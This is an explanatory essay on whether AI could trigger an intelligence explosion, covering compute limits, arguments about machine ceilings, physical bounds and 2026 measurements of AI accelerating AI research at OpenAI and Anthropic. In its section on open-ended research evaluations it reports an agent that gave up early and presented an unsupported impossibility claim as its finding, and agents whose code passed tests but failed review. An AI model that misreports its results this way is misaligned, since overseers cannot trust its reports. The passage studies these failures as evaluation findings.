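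There is little sign of that yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The loop is stronger within the AI industry, where revenue has grown about threefold a year. But AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, so a loss of investor confidence could slow the growth of compute even while the technology kept improving.

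Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. Capacity is still growing rapidly, but the cancellations show that money alone doesn't guarantee more compute. Governments might also limit development deliberately.

### How to recognise a compute bottleneck

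The clearest sign of a compute bottleneck would be that adding researchers, human or artificial, stops raising output when compute stays fixed. Naam's figures from OpenAI fit that pattern but don't prove a shortage of chips, because nobody held compute fixed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. Varying the number of AI workers, as in the test with teams of agents suggested earlier, would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

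The managers' answers would help show which input is scarcer today but would be of little use for estimating the elasticity. In the table of elasticities above, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 47% at 2.58, a difference too small for a manager to guess reliably. With a hundred times the labour, the increase is twofold at the lower elasticity and 35-fold at the higher one. Only AI workers make a test on that scale practical, since a company can run a hundred times as many copies for a week but can't hire a hundred times as many people.

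The test should also include a larger team with proportionally more compute. If output then rises strongly, compute was the bottleneck. If output still barely rises, either the researchers are duplicating one another's work or the problem has to be solved one step at a time. In both cases, more chips for experiments would not restart the loop.

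## Looking for ceilings and reasons it could be impossible

People who call an intelligence explosion impossible may mean that machines cannot reach human intelligence, that they cannot go far beyond it, or that they cannot do so quickly. Machines would never take over the work of improving AI if they could never match people at AI research, but falling short at other tasks wouldn't stop them.

If machines could match people but never far exceed them, there would be no superintelligence. But research might still speed up greatly, because a company could run millions of copies of a human-level researcher. A ceiling at human level doesn't by itself rule out the hundredfold pace set earlier as a test. If machines could far exceed people but only slowly, there would be no explosion, though Chalmers's conclusion could still be correct, since it allows for centuries.

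The claim about speed depends mainly on returns to research and bottlenecks. The other two are about what machines can do at all.

### Gödel, Dreyfus and Searle

The most technical argument that machines can't match people starts from a theorem in logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent, strong enough for basic arithmetic and simple enough for a computer to apply its rules, there are true statements it can't prove. He showed how to construct such a statement, which amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system".

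The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this rules out a mechanical mind. If a machine could prove exactly what Lucas could, he reasoned, it would be equivalent to some formal system. Lucas could then construct the Gödel statement for that system and see that it is true, but the machine couldn't prove it, so it wouldn't be his equal. Penrose's case for exotic quantum processes in the brain extends this argument.

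The weak step is Lucas's claim that he can see the statement is true. He can prove that *if* the system is consistent, the statement is true, but the system can prove that too. To go further, he would have to know that a system as complicated as a mind contains no contradictions, and nobody knows how to check that. Hilary Putnam had made this objection in 1960, before Lucas published. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that a machine can't prove one peculiar kind of statement, and that has no obvious bearing on designing chips or training methods.

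Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean is a formal system, so there are statements it can't prove, but this wasn't one of them. The proof doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose, who never denied that machines can prove what a formal system can prove. But it does show that a machine subject to Gödel's limit can still solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

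Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that skilled people rely on their bodies and a lifetime of habit, and that no programmer could write their skill down as rules. This was a good criticism of the AI of his day, which mostly used hand-written rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so their success weakens his conclusion about machines even though it supports his view of skill. His point about bodies is harder to dismiss, because the text that AI systems learn from leaves out know-how that people never put into words.

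In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book, matches incoming characters to outgoing ones, and answers questions as well as a native speaker. The person understands none of it, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of person, rule book and room understands Chinese. A room that answered questions about AI research equally well could help build a better AI, whether or not it understood them.

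Other sceptics named particular tasks they thought machines could not do. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI recalls that 80% of the mathematicians at a conference some 18 months earlier thought larger language models could never solve open research problems. They were proved wrong within two years. These failed predictions don't prove that there is no ceiling, but anyone who places one just above current systems should be able to explain what would cause it.

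### Chollet's argument from civilisation

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion. He wrote that intelligence is specialised for a particular body and environment, so a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long. He also argued that people with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without science because their surroundings gave them little chance to develop it. In his view, most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people, so improving one machine's "brain" would achieve little because its environment would hold it back. Chollet added that no individual has ever designed anything more intelligent than themselves. He argued that civilisation as a whole does that work, and that it has been improving itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

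Yudkowsky replied in the same year that human brains also work on the Moon, for which natural selection never prepared them, so specialised intelligence can evidently work well in unfamiliar settings. The point about civilisation is a good one against a lone machine, but AI systems learn from civilisation's books and use its software, and a company can run millions of copies that share their results, much as a society does. It is also no longer clear that people can't build something that outdoes them, at least in narrow fields. Alpöge wrote of the Riemann proof that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

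Chollet's argument still has some force against a society of copies, because the copies would have to learn about the world through experiments, which take time and equipment. But this is mainly an argument about speed, and it doesn't show that machines can't go far beyond people.

### Six places where progress could stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that an explosion could hit: the limits of intelligence itself, the available resources, the type of hardware, the type of algorithm, the training data, and the AI system it started from. He warns against assuming that only the limits of intelligence itself would stop it, an assumption that leads people to imagine something close to omniscience.

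Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts, and it would lose some games if it started from a bad enough position. Chaotic systems would also limit its predictions. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days.

The growth equations based on Jones's model have no ceiling. Ideas get harder to find, which slows progress but never stops it. Ord regards this as a by-product of the simple power law. A modeller can add a ceiling *K* by subtracting a term that starts small and later dominates:

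dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The relative growth rate is then k × (1 − A/K). When ability is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be without one, and at half the ceiling it is 50% slower. A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

Slowing gains in test scores can wrongly suggest that AI is approaching a limit. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that AI research has diminishing returns because annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%. Gains of 16 points a year would have taken a model from zero to full marks in just over six years, so they had to shrink whether or not AI was approaching a limit.

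### What physics allows

Thorstad gives physical limits as one reason for doubt, and the question is how far away they are. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

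The human brain runs on about 20 watts. In a 2020 review for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does, though his plausible range covered about four powers of ten. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts. To compare these figures with Landauer's bound, suppose each operation erases a thousand bits.

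| | Power for 10¹⁵ operations a second | Number that one gigawatt could run |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 700 watts | 1.4 million |
| Human brain | 20 watts | 50 million |
| Landauer's bound | 0.003 watts | 350 billion |

The last column ignores cooling and memory. The same number of operations also produces human-level work only with the right software. Still, the bound would allow chips about 240,000 times as efficient as an H100, or about 18 doublings. The bound applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that avoided erasure could in principle be even more efficient.

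Seth Lloyd worked out a more extreme limit in 2000. His "ultimate laptop" weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and turns all its mass into energy for computing. Quantum mechanics would allow it about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, some 10³⁵ times as many as an H100. Its contents would be at around a billion degrees, so no one could build it and the figure is only a theoretical maximum.

Practical ceilings are probably much lower. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Energy is limited too, though the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. Beyond the solar system, growth would be slow and at most cubic. Even at nearly the speed of light, expanding for ten times as long brings only about a thousand times as many stars within reach.

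No one knows the limit for algorithms, but human learning shows that they have room to improve. By about age thirteen, a child may have heard 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 100,000 times as much text. The comparison is imperfect because children also learn by seeing and touching, but it suggests that current methods use far more text than necessary.

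None of these limits is close to human intelligence, so physics doesn't support the claim that machines can't go far beyond people. But an explosion could quickly use up the remaining room for improvement. If the energy efficiency of chips doubled every month, they would complete the 18 doublings left before Landauer's bound in a year and a half.

### Whether a system has to understand itself

An explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI system that started it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a system needs a sufficiently complete model of itself to keep improving without human help, and that without one its improvements may level off or turn into decline.

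The idea comes from von Neumann, who wondered why machines usually make things simpler than themselves while living things can have more complex descendants. He thought a critical level of complexity separated the two cases. His self-reproducing machine has a builder, a copier, a controller and a blueprint of all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint and the builder construct a new machine from it, then attaches the copy to the new machine. The offspring can repeat the process and pass on any changes to the blueprint, so evolution can begin.

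Zhang and colleagues use simulation instead of building. They rely on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can work with a description of its own code. With it, they construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and produces a modified version, which then does the same. They prove that a finite, self-contained program can deliberately modify every part of itself only if it contains a complete description of itself and a way to run that description. They conjecture, but don't prove, that recursive self-improvement can't continue without this structure.

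Their review of experiments suggests that current language models don't have it. Models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and Huang and colleagues found that revision without outside feedback often made the answers worse. The evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour, but Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no such advantage. A language model also can't read a full description of itself, because it has far too many weights (the numbers adjusted during training) to fit into the text it can process at once.

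The theorem doesn't establish a ceiling for AI companies, because it applies to a program working alone. A company can inspect a system's weights, rewrite its training code and use one system to train another. Human engineers already improve AI systems that they can't fully explain. Evolution improved animals that had a genetic blueprint but couldn't simulate themselves, because survival determined which genetic changes were passed on.

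Even a perfect self-model might not help much. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a modification is an improvement, so a system would still need to test its changes. They also say that even a system with a perfect self-model would be subject to "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety with each generation. Their evidence is more convincing as a warning that a feedback loop tends to go wrong without an outside check on its results. The source of that check may therefore matter more than self-knowledge.

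### Fields where a computer can check the answer

Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In *The short age of dragon riders* (2026), the physicist Antoine Tilloy argues that the supply of human data is therefore no longer the bottleneck. Naam expects narrow superintelligence wherever machines can generate unlimited problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world. This is possible in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, but not in most other work, where progress could level off.

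Results in mathematics from autumn 2026 show how much automatic checking helps. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, so the model produced results for roughly one problem in eleven. That success rate is excellent if a computer can discard the failures, but much less useful if experts have to read every attempt. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs.

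The Riemann proof was about 17 million lines long. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it within a day, using several independent proof checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians were still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. The Riemann proof was far longer but quicker to check because software could verify it without anyone having to understand it.

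The result rules out a ceiling at the human level in at least one demanding field. It also came much sooner than experts expected. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Alpöge says he guided Claude towards the right approach.

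How the proof works is still unclear. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to require new theories, and nobody yet knows whether Claude invented any. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier partial result, while his colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was new. Alpöge has published no readable explanation, and Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the 250,000-page version he mentioned was a joke. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study.

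Even if the proof turns out to contain a deep new theory, it answers a question a person asked in 1859. Open-ended research also involves choosing the question and recognising a good answer when no checker exists. Tilloy finds that the best public models now beat most theoretical physicists at technical work, but are worse than the best researchers at thinking of good questions and getting out of dead ends. He expects that to change as companies train larger models.

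Bubeck gives a reason to agree. He says OpenAI's training methods are general, so the ability to find and fix errors in a long proof should carry over to other sciences. The record so far is less clear. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once asked Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad could do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that the gold medal would be just another benchmark, and Patel now says in *Grant Sanderson* that Sanderson was right. AI has improved in many other fields since then, but more slowly than in mathematics.

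In some fields, an automatic check would reward the wrong idea. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his model initially predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. A system trained to make the best predictions would have kept Ptolemy's. Patel uses this history in *Terence Tao* to argue that confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer, and that scientists meanwhile rely on judgement they can't fully explain.

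A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error or a program runs faster, but checking whether a research direction will prove useful in two years is much harder. When researchers gave AI agents two open-ended AI research questions, expert reviewers rejected both resulting papers, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

Results in mathematics don't automatically make AI better either. One of OpenAI's October results cuts the steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices to roughly n^2.25, compared with n³ for the standard method, but nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. For *n* = 10,000, the formula suggests a thousandfold reduction in steps for matrix multiplication, the main operation of a training run, but it leaves out a constant factor that can be enormous.

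Patel nevertheless sees the progress in checkable fields as a sign of what will happen in AI research. He predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He also accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result (Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). His first prediction could come true without the second. If the checkable parts of AI research were enough to keep the loop going, AI could improve very quickly at mathematics, programming and its own training while medicine and politics changed much more slowly. In that case, there would be no singularity by the test set earlier.

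Better evidence on this ceiling would come from letting AI systems choose research directions without human guidance, then seeing whether human researchers adopt the results. AI companies would probably know within a year or two whether a new training method was worth keeping, whereas astronomers took generations to settle on Copernicus's idea.

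## Measuring how far AI already speeds up AI research

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published figures on the work AI does in their laboratories. The reported gains include a twelvefold increase in personal productivity and an increase of less than 20% in the pace of progress. Much of the difference comes from what each figure measures.

Ideally, someone would compare how fast the same researchers, with the same chips, make progress with and without AI. No AI company has published such a comparison, so the evidence is indirect. The table ranks the available measures from weakest to strongest.

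| Measure | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Hours that agents run | It includes useless work |
| Output | Lines of code, number of experiments | Quality may fall, and extra chips also allow more experiments |
| Tasks completed | Share of four-hour tasks that agents finish alone | Staff choose which tasks to hand over |
| Speed of research | Time a project takes with and without AI | People judge their own speed badly |
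| Speed of capability growth | Points gained per year on a benchmark index | Money, staff and chips affect it too |

The speed of capability growth is the measure closest to what the singularity hypothesis is about, but it is the hardest to attribute to AI. Usage measures hours of work that certainly come from AI, but that work may achieve nothing.

### Usage and output

OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), counts eight hours of an agent running as one agent-workday. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio was below one before June and later reached 5.7, according to iXBT's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day in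 August. By October the median was $2,400, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day, according to the company's November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). These totals measure usage, so an agent that spends all day on a dead end adds as much to them as one that finds a better training method.

The number of experiments each researcher runs is a somewhat better measure. In August, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company had far more compute by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. It also warns that as agents take over the easy parts of research, the parts hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. It therefore doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as these numbers.

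OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help, which is a small sign that AI is really useful in their work. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support have declined. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

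### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has reached that goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

"Under human direction" matters a great deal here. Over the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The November update counts what agents did with no help at all:

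| Human time the task would take | Finished alone, March | Finished alone, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, then, an agent working without human help could finish about one in three tasks that were roughly a working day long. This is compatible with the intern milestone, because an intern can ask for help.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

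These rates are rough. For the September data, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed, and it excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. The company also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The rise from March to October exaggerates the improvement if staff learned which tasks agents do well, but understates it if they started handing over harder ones.

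Anthropic reports a 76% success rate in May on its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. This isn't comparable with OpenAI's 35%, because a copy of Claude did the judging and Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by length. According to Naam, another Anthropic graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none entirely by itself.

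### Sixteen minutes or nine hours

METR's time horizons suggest much more independence. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, completed tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was about three hours. These estimates are very uncertain, even for weaker models. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

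Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such horizons with real work. He calculates that on tasks inside the companies, agents succeed 80% of the time when the task takes a human about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and broken tools. He had to extrapolate the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, using a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80% horizon. This gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times their horizons on real work.

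Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but someone who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, this difference alone could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest probably arises because benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check, as Lee notes, while workplace tasks depend on other tasks and on people who change their minds. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a few real software tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

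Reliability on short tasks matters because research strings many of them together. An agent that succeeds at 80% of 16-minute tasks and can't recover from a failure will complete ten in a row only 11% of the time. Agents do notice and fix some of their own errors, so the real odds are better than that, but compounding failures help explain why researchers keep having to step in.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. But the choice of 80% affects the result. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At success rates in that range, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the trend on METR's benchmark would predict about a threefold rise. So Naam seems right that benchmarks greatly overstate how long agents can work alone today,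 but his case that real-world progress is slow is weaker.

### Research with a score and research without one

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The company's own training code presumably can't be sped up so easily, since its engineers have spent years on it.

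A second Anthropic experiment had agents research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

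Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, gave various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's next step was better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. With 129 cases, the margin of error is about eight points either way. More importantly, Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so 50% on this test is well short of human level. The company acknowledges this and uses the test only to compare models.

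All three tests have a fixed goal or a known outcome. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a problem with neither. In what they call shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the question.

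They ran it on two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional credit for experiments, full control of a computer and access to the web. It could also start other agents to help and use several AI tools to review its drafts.

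The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the first scored 2 and the second 1.

Engineering did not hold the agents back. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix, as nine of eleven co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected. Their first ideas were also good, and both sets of authors recognised their own early approaches among them.

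The agents tested those ideas badly, using small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropping ideas as soon as a result disappointed. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist and reported that as its finding. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy".

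The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also forgot instructions as the days went by, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

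Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software, to check whether their original set-up had caused the agent's mistakes. The new agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset to work with, but it made most of the same mistakes and used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, though they objected mainly to basic reasoning and choice of data. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Both companies have since built stronger models. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from October, could be used to test these newer models on a larger scale. It has 15 open problems, each based on follow-up work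 that a paper's own author proposed.

It is also unclear how much this kind of research matters for AI progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists told the company that most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. Those who work on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. Some who work on the first, largest stage said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

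### How much faster people work

The obvious way to find out whether AI speeds people up is a randomized trial. METR ran one with software developers in early 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster.

Agents have improved a lot since then, but repeating the trial has become difficult. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to do any task without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI are likely to be among those who refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit. It is also hard to record how long each task takes when one developer runs several agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

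Companies therefore ask their staff how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. By October, users of its best internal model estimated their own gain at about twelvefold in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

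The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such answers, since the developers in it got even the direction of the effect wrong. Such answers can also overstate the speedup, because people spend the time they save on things that were never worth doing by hand. In one month Claude fixed over 800 faults in Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Without Claude nobody would have spent four years on it, so the company didn't gain four years of its engineer's normal work. METR (2026) therefore asks people about the value of what they produce as well as their speed, and expects the speed figures to be too high.

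OpenAI instead asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Someone who would give up at most 40% of their colleagues thinks 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, which makes each person with agents worth about 1.7 without, far below four or twelve. The question is hypothetical, and the answers may be too low because a team that loses 40% of its people also loses what they know. But asking about a trade-off makes people think about what they would lose, which asking about speed doesn't.

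### From four times the code to faster progress

Even an accurate fourfold gain on some tasks would mean much less than fourfold progress. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week writing code and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. With AI, this person produces four times as much code and does the same amount of everything else. A simple formula that METR (2026) applies to Anthropic's figures raises the increase in code to the power of coding's old share of the time:

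research output = 4^0.5 = 2

The researcher's output has doubled. Anthropic reports an eightfold increase, for which the formula gives 2.83. If AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code, METR's range falls to 2.33–2.66, and it would fall further if the new code is wordier than the old.

Now suppose that everyone in the company doubles their output in this way while the supply of chips stays the same. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the same kind of formula applies again:

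research effort = 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4

A fourfold increase in code amounts to about 40% more research effort. Duplicated work would reduce that gain further, while more chips would raise it, although the part from chips wouldn't be due to AI.

People might instead become four times as fast at everything. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. The author believes a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require a speedup of about eight times. If the relationship follows a power law, these figures imply that working four times as fast would make progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

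### How fast the systems improve

METR made the most direct attempt to measure this between August and October 2026, when it interviewed Anthropic staff and had access to the company's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-defined tasks are improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible.

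The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi adds that outsiders could miss the speed-up because someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace hasn't otherwise changed, while the scores of the unreleased models show a steeper trend.

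Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stresses that this share is very uncertain. Naam cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out either explanation, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR saw internal evidence that the economists lacked, which is a reason to give its estimate more weight.

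On METR's central figures, 80% of the extra speed is 0.72 of the 0.9. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast:

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

That is about 1.6 years of human-only progress per calendar year, the unit proposed earlier for testing the hypothesis. In that unit, 100 would count as a break in history. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.1. The true values may be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little in the period METR used for comparison. On the ratios from Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, a 1.6-fold gain would correspond to people working three or four times as fast. That fits the answers Anthropic's staff gave in March much better than their twelvefold estimate in October, which METR considered very weak evidence.

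OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. According to iXBT, the models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. Epoch AI's estimate for progress since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two figures cover overlapping periods and come from different versions of the index, so comparing them is a poor test of acceleration.

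The index may exaggerate progress in the work that the shadow evaluations tested, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used as a baseline. The scores could also understate AI's contribution. If each new point takes more research than the last, even keeping the old pace would require more effort.

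People are still essential to AI research. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

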